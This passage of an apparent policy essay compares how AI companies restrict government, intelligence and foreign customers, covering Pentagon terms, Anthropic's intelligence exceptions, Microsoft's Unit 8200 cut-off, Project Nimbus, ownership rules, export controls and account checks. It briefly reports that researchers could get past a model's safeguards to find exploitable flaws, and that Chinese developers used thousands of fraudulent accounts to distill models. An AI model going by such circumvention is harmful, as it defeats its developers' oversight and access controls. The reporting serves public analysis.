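| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate tracking, even with purchased data | Should not happen on a mass scale "without appropriate human oversight" | No limit reported | No limit reported |
| Autonomous weapons | Barred where law or policy requires human control | Should not happen "without appropriate human oversight" | No limit reported | Human oversight in some situations, at one unnamed company |
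| Who controls safety settings | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, which adjusts them at the government's request | Not reported | Not reported |
| Contract text the company has published | About 260 words | None | None | None |

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer. The public can't check whether the Pentagon did, because most of the texts are still secret:

- OpenAI has not released the full agreement, including any language that freezes the law, the terms for ending the contract and the provision on the NSA. The March additions were still unsigned when OpenAI announced them, and no signed copy is public.
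- The government has redacted the "System Oversight" section and the final wording on Mission Models, and in September it still owed The Intercept the correct version of P00003.
- The Intercept was also still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified agreements. The papers it has from those two companies contain no oversight section, but they cover earlier work, so they don't show whether the classified deals have one.
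- The Pentagon has not disclosed how much it is paying each of the companies it announced in May.

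## Intelligence agencies

OpenAI says the NSA and similar agencies can't use its Pentagon service without a new agreement. Anthropic began supplying intelligence agencies in 2024, under contracts that relaxed its usage policy for them. Without some exception, the policy's ban on tracking people without their consent would have ruled out most of their work besides administration.

Intelligence agencies also work in secret, so a supplier seldom learns what they did with its product. Their promise to obey the law gives a supplier less assurance than another customer's would, because the government sometimes keeps its interpretation of the law secret too. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) filed in support of Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, gives examples. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department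 lawyers secretly approved StellarWind, an NSA programme of warrantless wiretapping. For almost a decade, the NSA also collected records of nearly every phone call in the United States under a different law, which covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. The government reasoned that all the records were relevant because a small fraction might one day prove useful.

American law also lets these agencies do things to foreigners abroad that they may not do to people at home. A supplier has to decide whether to make the same distinction in its own rules.

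### Anthropic's exceptions, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024 Anthropic announced contractual exceptions allowing "carefully selected government agencies" to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Few people would object to these examples, but the permission seems equally to cover reading the intercepted emails of an ally's trade negotiators, if US law allows it.

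In Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page still online in December 2025, the company lists what it considers when an agency asks for such terms:

- whether the model suits the proposed work
- the agency's legal powers
- its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under

Most of the reasons for refusing an intelligence agency concern the customer more than the work. Anthropic could agree to translate an intercepted cable for one agency and refuse to translate the same cable for another.

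A contractual exception is of little use if the model refuses the work. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at reading intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and important foreign languages. Anthropic offers them only to US national security customers working in classified environments. The Pentagon had used the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, three months before the announcement. Anthropic names Palantir as one partner that has built Claude into work on classified networks.

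According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the exceptions in the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners covered offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection" as well as analysis. The NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) are part of the Pentagon, but the CIA is not, and the court's account of these terms doesn't cover it.

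| Step | What the chosen agencies could do | What stayed forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions of June 2024 | Foreign intelligence analysis, using only models with a low danger rating (AI Safety Level 2) | Everything else in the usage policy, including disinformation, weapons design or use, censorship and malicious cyber operations |
| Claude Gov, announced June 2025 | Anthropic suggested intelligence analysis, threat assessment, strategic planning and operational support | The announcement named no limits, but the Pentagon's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
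| Public help page, December 2025 | Foreign intelligence analysis, with the same limit on models | The 2024 list, with "domestic surveillance" now named as well |
| Pentagon terms, January 2026 | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare; the court names no others |

Moving from analysis to collection was a big step. When an analyst has Claude translate a foreign general's intercepted emails, the agency already holds them, and somebody else decided to intercept them. In collection, Claude may help decide whose emails to take. The ACLU and CDT note that American intelligence agencies want AI to help select surveillance targets. The court doesn't specify which kinds of collection Anthropic allowed, but the word "certain" implies that the company ruled some out.

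The help page and the Pentagon's terms are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 Anthropic still told the public that its ban on "malicious cyber operations" applied to agencies granted exceptions, but a month later the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations. Perhaps Anthropic doesn't count an attack as malicious if a government has lawfully ordered it. The page also says that Anthropic "may" allow foreign intelligence analysis "for example", which leaves room for other deals. Still, an ordinary reader would have concluded that no agency could use Claude to break into a foreign network.

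The Pentagon's terms also differ from the help page on surveillance. The help page's ban on "domestic surveillance" would cover following a single suspect within the United States, but the Pentagon's terms, which ban "mass surveillance of Americans", might not. According to Albergotti, Anthropic was relying on the broader ban when it turned down contractors working for federal law enforcement in September 2025. So the Pentagon's intelligence staff may have had more freedom to watch an individual American than the FBI did. That would be odd, but the court only summarises the Pentagon's terms, and the full text may be stricter.

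Someone who distrusts tailored exceptions could argue from this history that each permission made the next one easier to grant. Anthropic could answer that it promised in 2024 to keep reviewing these partnerships, and that it loosened the terms as it learned more about the customer and the models. The public learned how far the exceptions had gone only because Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court.

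### Whose data counts as domestic

A ban on domestic surveillance needs a definition of the people it protects. The ACLU and CDT use "Americans" to mean everybody in the United States plus US persons abroad. A French exchange student in Boston is an American under their definition but not a US person. The district court describes Anthropic's limit as protecting "Americans" without saying who counts as one. OpenAI's March wording covers US persons and nationals, so a literal reading excludes the student.

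Even a clearly defined line is hard to apply to the data that agencies buy from brokers. The broker X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps, and sold users' locations to US military customers. The DIA buys phone location data and stores the locations inside the United States in a separate database, which its staff need only internal approval to search. The NSA and other parts of the Pentagon have also bought records that can reveal which websites Americans visit.

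An agency can describe such a purchase as foreign intelligence, since foreigners are the people it is looking for. But the data arrives mixed, and American law does little to separate it:

- The Stored Communications Act, passed in 1986, restricts what the government can demand from communications and computing providers. It doesn't cover data brokers.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) doesn't explicitly regulate purchases, and the Pentagon maintains that its purchases fall outside the act.
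- In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a suspect's phone-location records. The DIA calls the ruling "narrow" and says that it doesn't address purchases.

Suppose an analyst buys a worldwide location file, finds the phones that visited a militant training camp abroad, and asks a model to list every phone that has since spent a night near one of them. The search starts with foreigners, but some of the phones it finds may belong to their cousins in Michigan. The records have no names attached, which used to slow this kind of work, but a model can match phones to names by combining the file with other data, as easily for millions of phones as for ten. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably not stop this search, but it should stop the analyst from running the same search on every phone in Michigan. The court record doesn't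 show that the contract specified where between these two cases the ban begins to apply.

The same problem arises with intercepted messages. Section 702 of FISA lets the government target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. It has nearly 300,000 targets and takes in hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in contact with a target. Agencies keep the Americans' messages for years and encourage analysts to search them, again without a warrant. The ACLU and CDT supported Anthropic, but they cite a New York Times report that the company had not objected to Claude being used on information collected under FISA. They say this "invites important questions" about where Anthropic draws its red lines. Anthropic may have been worried mainly about data that no court supervises, such as brokers' files, whereas a special court oversees collection under Section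 702.

The filing is an advocate's brief, but its account of the purchases is based partly on the DIA's own memorandum and on letters from senior officials. It has less evidence for its warnings about AI, and the two groups concede that the public knows relatively little about how the government uses these tools.

### People who are not American

Rosen's objection that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's limits protect foreigners from mass surveillance is strongest for bulk collection abroad. Under a presidential order, the NSA intercepts communications outside the United States without warrants. The ACLU and CDT cite press reports from 2013 and 2014 that it gathered nearly five billion records of mobile phone locations and nearly 200 million text messages a day. It also recorded every mobile call made in the Bahamas. The two limits that Anthropic defended in 2026 would not protect people there.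 Anthropic's ordinary usage policy would have protected them, because it forbids tracking anyone without consent, regardless of nationality, but the exceptions removed that protection.

Treating foreigners differently has a reasonable defence. A government can arrest its own residents, and if it can identify every critic it may escape the control of its own voters. It usually has much less power over people abroad, and legislatures set up foreign intelligence agencies to spy on them. This is a good argument for reading a foreign general's emails but a weak one for recording a whole country's phone calls, and it fails where an agency can pass what it hears to its country's army and the army can act on it.

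Who counts as "foreign" also depends on the agency's country. Anthropic's help page doesn't limit the exceptions to American agencies. If a British agency got permission for "foreign intelligence analysis" with no other limits, Americans would count as foreign. A company that serves several allied agencies would have to either name a protected nationality in each contract or protect everyone. Microsoft, which sells to governments around the world, says it protects everyone.

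### Microsoft and the Israeli intercepts

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The system had reportedly been running since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank (The Decoder, *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*, 2026). Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes.

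Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. After the Guardian's story, Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to look again. On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The review found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft did not look at what the ministry had stored, because it promises customers not to.

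Smith based the decision on the principle that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. He said the company had applied this principle "in every country around the world". It holds regardless of the nationality of the customer or the people under surveillance. It would seem to forbid supporting the NSA's recording of calls in the Bahamas, while Anthropic's two limits would permit it.

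Microsoft enforced the rule narrowly, continuing to supply the ministry with other software, cloud and AI services and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, but doesn't report what the ministry replied. Microsoft also promises stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously. EFF, a digital rights group, complains that Microsoft still hasn't disclosed its full findings or exactly which services it suspended.

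The cut-off probably did little to stop the surveillance, because Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's first story, weeks before Microsoft acted. Sources said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. The cut-off allowed Microsoft to say that it was no longer storing the calls, but the company also lost business. The military's computing units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, The Decoder reports.

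### The Nimbus contract

Unlike Microsoft, Google and Amazon reportedly gave up the right to cut off Israeli state bodies. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military and security services. A month after Microsoft's cut-off, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published an investigation based on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to the text republished by The Wire, the contract forbids the companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that cut off a state body would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

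Israeli officials had anticipated a case much like Unit 8200's. One document describes the risk that the suppliers might decide "a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it. The officials expected pressure from employees, shareholders and foreign courts. The companies reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these conditions.

According to an analysis by Israel's finance ministry, Israel may use any of the services as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms resemble an "any lawful use" clause but favour the customer in two ways. First, the only relevant surveillance law is Israel's, even though both suppliers are American. Second, the suppliers can't withdraw over misuse, whereas OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon contract over a breach.

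The investigation describes a second demand. If a foreign court orders a supplier to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the supplier must send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount depends on the country's dialling code, so an American order would mean 1,000 shekels and an Italian one 3,900. Israeli officials noted that the demand "might collide" with US law.

Google said it was "false" to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity. It said it had been clear about the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern Nimbus, and that nothing had changed, but it declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. Amazon said it had no processes for getting around its confidentiality obligations, and that it doesn't see customers' workloads or discuss customers without their consent. Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it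 makes companies break the law "baseless". It wouldn't disclose the terms, but said both companies are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests".

None of these replies denies that the contract stops the companies from suspending a state body. Google's answer and the leaked documents could both be true. The Intercept had earlier reported that an "adjusted" set of policies, agreed between Google and Israel, governs Nimbus instead of Google's general cloud terms. If so, an acceptable use policy would apply to Unit 8200, but not the one Google publishes.

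## Foreign governments, excluded countries and foreign-owned companies

Microsoft withdrew some services from Unit 8200 because of what the unit had stored on them, but many foreign customers never get an account at all, because of where they are, who owns them or which state they belong to. These three tests can give different results, though people tend to combine them by saying that a firm "doesn't serve China". An American student in Shanghai fails only on location, while a Singapore software company owned by a group in Hangzhou fails only on ownership. A ministry in Riyadh passes both of those tests, so whether it can buy depends on what the seller thinks of the Saudi government.

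### Where the user is

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, but not a list of those where it doesn't. In June 2026, the places missing from the list included China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and Venezuela.

OpenAI supports several countries that aren't democracies, including Saudi Arabia, Turkmenistan, Eritrea and Taliban-ruled Afghanistan. The list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* leaves out more than a dozen countries that OpenAI supports, among them Afghanistan, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Sudan, but it also includes Saudi Arabia and Turkmenistan. Anthropic gives "legal, regulatory, and security risks" as its reason for excluding regions. That could mean sanctions in one case and fraud in another, so it would be rash to read either list as a ranking of governments.

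OpenAI may also refuse the government of a country on the list. The list includes Afghanistan, so it doesn't bar a shopkeeper in Kabul from using OpenAI's API. But the United States has sanctioned the Taliban, so an Afghan ministry may fall under OpenAI's separate ban on restricted parties.

For a while, most determined users could get around the lists of supported countries. OpenAI's list already left out China in 2024, but many developers there used the company's tools through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. That June, OpenAI told them it would start blocking their traffic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024). Yicai Global reports that the block started on July 9 and also covered Hong Kong and Macao. The rule hadn't changed, and it was unclear why OpenAI chose to enforce it then. Two Chinese companies, Alibaba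 and the start-up Zhipu, responded by inviting the affected developers to switch to their models.

Rules based on location also affect people they probably aren't aimed at. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a user who travels to an unsupported country may be unable to log in there, and may still get an error after returning home. OpenAI also blocks payment methods from unsupported countries, so a Russian engineer who has moved to Tbilisi can pay with a Georgian bank card but not a Russian one.

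### Who owns the customer

A list of excluded countries doesn't cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic said companies from excluded regions were still using its services through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and it adopted an ownership rule to stop them. The rule bars organisations whose ownership puts them under control from places where Anthropic doesn't permit its products, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies headquartered in those places. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called it the first formal public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

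The word "headquartered" matters because many Chinese technology groups are incorporated offshore. Alibaba's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Hangzhou, so a test based on incorporation would not have covered it.

Ownership often runs through several companies, which makes it less obvious how to count it. For example, a holding company in Singapore might own 60% of Kestrel, an invented Singaporean software firm, while a company in Shenzhen owns 70% of the holding company.

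One method is to multiply the stakes. The Shenzhen company has 70% of 60% of Kestrel, or 42%, which is below the threshold, so Kestrel could open an account. The other method is to check for control at each link. The Shenzhen company has a majority of the holding company and can choose its directors, and the holding company has the same control over Kestrel. The Shenzhen company therefore controls Kestrel, and Anthropic would refuse Kestrel as a customer.

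Anthropic's wording supports the second method, but not conclusively. The announcement doesn't define "indirectly", so a lawyer for Kestrel could argue that it means the multiplied stake. But the 50% test is only an example of a broader rule about control. The test begins with "This includes", and under Anthropic's commercial terms, which make the policy on supported regions part of the contract, "including" is not limiting. Even if Kestrel passed the 50% test, it would still be unable to explain why it isn't under control from China.

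The purpose of the rule also supports counting link by link. Anthropic is worried about orders from the Chinese state, and a majority owner can pass an order down the chain in full. Multiplication measures roughly how much of Kestrel's profit ends up in Shenzhen, in this case 42%. A rule based on multiplication would also be easy to evade. In a chain of five companies below the parent, with a 51% holding at every link, the parent's multiplied stake in the last company is about 3.5%, but it still controls all five. The US Treasury counts link by link for a similar purpose when it decides which companies a sanctioned person owns.

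In a single chain of ownership, the link-by-link method excludes every firm that multiplication excludes, because the product can exceed 50% only if every stake in the chain does. This can fail when ownership branches. Suppose a Chinese company owns 45% of a firm directly and 40% of a second company, which owns the other 55%. The Chinese company has no majority stake in either, but its combined stake in the firm is 67% (45% directly, plus 40% of 55%, or 22%, through the second company). On any natural reading, that is more than 50% "directly or indirectly".

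| Customer | Combined stake of companies in China | Likely result under Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel: 60% held by a company that is 70% Chinese-owned | 42% | Excluded, because China controls both links |
| Firm with the branching ownership above | 67% | Excluded |
| Firm with two unrelated Chinese shareholders, 30% each | 60% | Excluded, since the rule refers to "companies" in the plural |
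| Firm 49% Chinese-owned, with one Singaporean owner of 51% | 49% | Accepted, unless a side agreement gives the Chinese owner control |
| Firm 49% Chinese-owned, with the rest spread over thousands of small shareholders | 49% | Probably excluded |
| California firm whose Chinese founders live there and own all of it | 0% | Accepted |

The two firms with a 49% Chinese owner show why the percentage alone wouldn't be enough to establish control. A shareholder with 49% usually loses votes to one with 51%, but usually wins if nobody else has more than 1%, because most small investors don't vote. To tell these firms apart, Anthropic would need to see the share register and any voting agreements, which customers don't normally provide when opening a software account.

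The California start-up should pass easily, because the rule concerns where a company is controlled from, not its founders' nationality or descent. A Delaware company is a more doubtful case if its founder owns 80% of it and runs it from Shanghai. The 50% test covers only ownership by companies, so the founder's shares don't count towards it. But the broader wording about control probably applies, because the Chinese authorities can give orders to the founder as easily as to a company.

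### Alibaba in Singapore

OpenAI and Google don't have a rule like this. In July 2026, both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal because US law has no general ban on supplying AI services to companies on that list.

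OpenAI doesn't allow access from inside China. But according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*, it does let "certain companies" that are based there or have Chinese owners use its models in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. Google said its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under its ordinary terms. So Kestrel could be a customer of OpenAI or Google even if Anthropic turned it away.

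OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mostly about whether monitoring customers can replace excluding them. OpenAI has some evidence that it can. In June it cut off API users affiliated with Alibaba after it suspected them of copying its models, so its use-based rule has worked at least once. Monitoring would do less about Anthropic's main fear, that the Chinese state could later give a customer orders, because the customer's prompts would not look suspicious beforehand. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is closer to Anthropic's view. He would keep the most advanced models from companies based in China, wherever they use them.

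An AI company that refuses customers based on who owns them also depends on customers to follow a rule that no law backs. Ant, a Chinese financial technology company, gave its employees Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). This broke Anthropic's terms but apparently did not break American or Chinese law. Some companies also got access to Claude through foreign subsidiaries that bought it on Microsoft's cloud.

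Microsoft reportedly sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies too. Digital Today, repeating a story from a cryptocurrency outlet, names ByteDance, Ant, Tencent and Meituan as users. This is weak evidence, though Microsoft's code of conduct wouldn't forbid the sales.

Alibaba has asked a US court to take it off the 1260H list, calling the Pentagon's decision "arbitrary and capricious". Alibaba can at least demand the Pentagon's reasons. A company that Anthropic excludes under its ownership rule has no comparable finding to dispute, because Anthropic isn't accusing it of anything. Anthropic excludes a Chinese-owned maker of children's games on the same terms as a supplier of missile parts. This seems to me the best objection to the rule, and Anthropic's answer has to be that it can't tell in advance which of the two will receive a government order.

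### Which governments the firms want to serve

Anthropic's announcement cites both "democratic interests" and "US and allied strategic interests". OpenAI's principles for national security work also favour the United States and its allies, and treat democracy as one factor among several. Democracy and alignment with the United States often give the same result as standards, as they do for Britain and Japan. They give different results for a democracy that isn't an American ally, such as India, and for an undemocratic monarchy that is friendly to the United States.

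Singapore does not clearly meet either standard, because it has no mutual defence treaty with the United States and one party has governed it since independence. Yet all of these firms have sought it out. eWeek's *OpenAI Bets S$300M on Singapore as Its Asian Applied AI Hub* describes a memorandum with the government under which OpenAI will open its first applied AI lab outside the United States, with engineers who help local organisations use models in their work. Google has its own agreement with Singapore. Anthropic opened an office there in October 2026 and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety, model evaluation, responsible adoption and incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026).

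These are civilian agreements, and it is hard to see what harm they do. But Singapore's appeal has more to do with its position than with its constitution. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, says the country has spent decades presenting itself as trustworthy to all sides, and notes that Tencent has expanded there too. Anthropic is therefore a partner of Singapore's government while refusing some of the Chinese-owned companies that use the city as a base.

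The Gulf monarchies are further from a democratic standard. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of supported countries. Nothing in Anthropic's published rules obviously prevents a Saudi ministry from using Claude to translate documents, though the bans on censorship and on tracking people without consent would apply to it as to everyone else. OpenAI's principles at least provide for such cases.

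Anthropic's position is more awkward. It supports its ownership rule with a compulsion argument about "authoritarian regions like China", but the argument presumably also applies to a company that the Saudi state owns outright. That company passes the test because Saudi Arabia is on the list. One can defend the distinction on the grounds that Saudi Arabia is a partner of the United States and China is a rival. This is a reasonable basis for a rule, but "authoritarian" is the wrong word for it, because the distinction depends on whose side a government is on.

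Meta's standard is the easiest for an outsider to check, because its exception for military use of Llama names the countries it covers. An officer from any other country can quickly see that it isn't covered, but under OpenAI's principles would have to apply and wait for an answer. Naming countries also has drawbacks. A government may be insulted at being left out, and the company must revise its list after a coup in a listed country.

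### When Washington decides

The US government sets some of these limits itself. Sanctions are the most familiar. Export controls are less settled, and the government has changed its position on how they treat ownership more than once in the past fifteen months.

A few weeks after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a similar one. Under this Affiliates Rule, a foreign company owned 50% or more by certain listed parties faced the same export restrictions as its owner. Anthropic's test requires more than 50% ownership. The bureau suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. While the rule is suspended, the restrictions generally apply only to listed companies, not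 their subsidiaries, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* explains.

The government has moved in the opposite direction on computing power. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries.

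Kestrel's ultimate parent is presumably the company in Shenzhen. A data centre in Malaysia might therefore need a licence for the chips it uses to serve Kestrel on a large scale, while OpenAI could go on selling Kestrel the answers its models produce. Constantin reports that people in Washington are worried that such sales are legal. One reason to treat chips and answers differently is that a company can train its own models on rented chips, but a good enough model may be just as useful to an army.

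### The June 2026 order

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign staff (Fortune, 2026).

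Unlike the other restrictions in this section, this one depends on the individual user's nationality. The order excluded even a Canadian engineer at an American company in Seattle. Anthropic said it had no feasible way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, including American customers.

The government's worry was about cyberattacks. A US company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That is a serious concern, and the law firm accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence services had a factual basis. It found the legal grounds much less familiar, for several reasons:

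- Earlier controls had covered a model's weights or source code, the files someone would need to run or rebuild it. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.
- Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, with no transfer of the technology or its source code, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.
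- One of the two provisions that Commerce relied on deals with military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered foreigners from every country, whatever they wanted to do.

A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew it before the larger questions had an answer.

On June 26, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls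 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored them the next day.

For a few days, Anthropic supplied Mythos only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI faced a milder restriction that month, when it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Customers could not have predicted this from either company's usage policy. A hospital in Toronto, for example, could have lost access to Mythos overnight even if it met every condition Anthropic had published.

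Foreign buyers will probably remember that, even though the order lasted less than three weeks. *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that Chinese developers, who already competed on price, can now also present themselves as the more reliable suppliers. The claim is strongest for open-weight models. If the Toronto hospital had downloaded one and run it on its own computers, neither the developer nor any government could have switched it off from abroad. The same is true of an army that runs a downloaded model.

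## How firms check who the customer is and what it does

To enforce a rule, a company needs to know who the customer is or what it is doing, and be able to cut off a customer who breaks the rule. A developer has no control over how an army uses an open-weight model it has downloaded, and hardly more control over some other forms of access.

| Route | Who knows the customer | Who sees the use | Who can stop it | How fast |
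|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | The developer, if the account details are true | The developer | The developer | At once, for one answer or one account |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company, and the developer if it asks for details | The cloud company, within its privacy promises; the developer's view depends on their contract | Either company | Quickly once someone decides, but Microsoft took seven weeks over Unit 8200 |
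| Contractor's product | The contractor | The contractor and its client | The contractor, or the developer by cutting off the contractor | Months, if the model is built deep into the product |
| Isolated government network | Everyone involved | The government | The government | Months |
| Open-weight model | Possibly nobody | The user | The user | The developer can't stop it |

AI developers often know little about the identity of the customers whose activity they can monitor most closely. Anthropic can monitor what people type into personal accounts, but it may have little evidence of who they are beyond what they say. On the Pentagon's classified networks, it knew exactly who the customer was but saw none of the work. OpenAI says it avoids this problem at the Pentagon by running its model only in a cloud where it controls the safety software.

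The developer of an open-weight model may not know who uses it or what they use it for. Anthropic argues that it is very difficult to monitor how people use such models, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. This argument suits Anthropic, which sells closed models, but Meta's experience supports it. When researchers linked to China's army built a military tool on Meta's Llama, Meta could say that they had broken its policy, but it couldn't cut off their access by closing an account.

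### Direct accounts

Anthropic's Safeguards Team looks for breaches of the company's usage policy. If the team suspects one, Anthropic may warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. The company's real-time safeguards can also block a single answer.

These checks cover what people do and reveal little about who employs them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, described paying for Claude privately and doing in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. Anthropic presumably sees the official as an ordinary subscriber, so a rule against serving the Pentagon would probably never have affected the account. The Pentagon's rule against using Anthropic did not affect it either.

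Anthropic's usage policy contains a few rules about identity, such as those on banned users and unsupported regions. To enforce them, the company has to work out whether two accounts belong to the same organisation, or whether the person using an account is the one who opened it.

### False accounts and distillation

Nobody knows how often such checks fail, because a firm can count only the false accounts it finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most precise public figures. It reports that the company had identified about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

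Anthropic said the three were using Claude for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But Anthropic forbids customers to distill Claude without permission, and its regional rules exclude Chinese companies anyway.

Anthropic had to find about 24,000 accounts to keep out three companies. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks, so a typical account might not have stood out. The content of a request may not reveal much either. A student and a rival laboratory could ask the same calculus question, and the breach lies in how the laboratory uses the answer.

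The accusation came from a competitor, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported it. In September, the NSA, CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). The advisory names the same three developers as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says they extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

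The advisory suggests that the problem extends well beyond Anthropic, though it isn't entirely independent evidence, since the agencies may have relied partly on what the developers told them. According to the advisory, the copying had begun by late 2024. OpenAI started blocking traffic from China that July, so either the block didn't keep these companies out for long or they never relied on the connections it closed.

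Anthropic responded by naming the companies, and in June 2026 OpenAI cut off API users affiliated with Alibaba. The agencies recommended countermeasures to other organisations. All of these steps came after the copying. Closing an account prevents further queries, but the copier keeps the answers it already has and can still use a model trained on them.

A ministry that wanted to use Claude for surveillance without permission might need one account rather than thousands, which would make it harder to detect by volume. But its requests might make it easier to identify, because a list of dissidents looks more suspicious than a calculus question.

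### Vetted access

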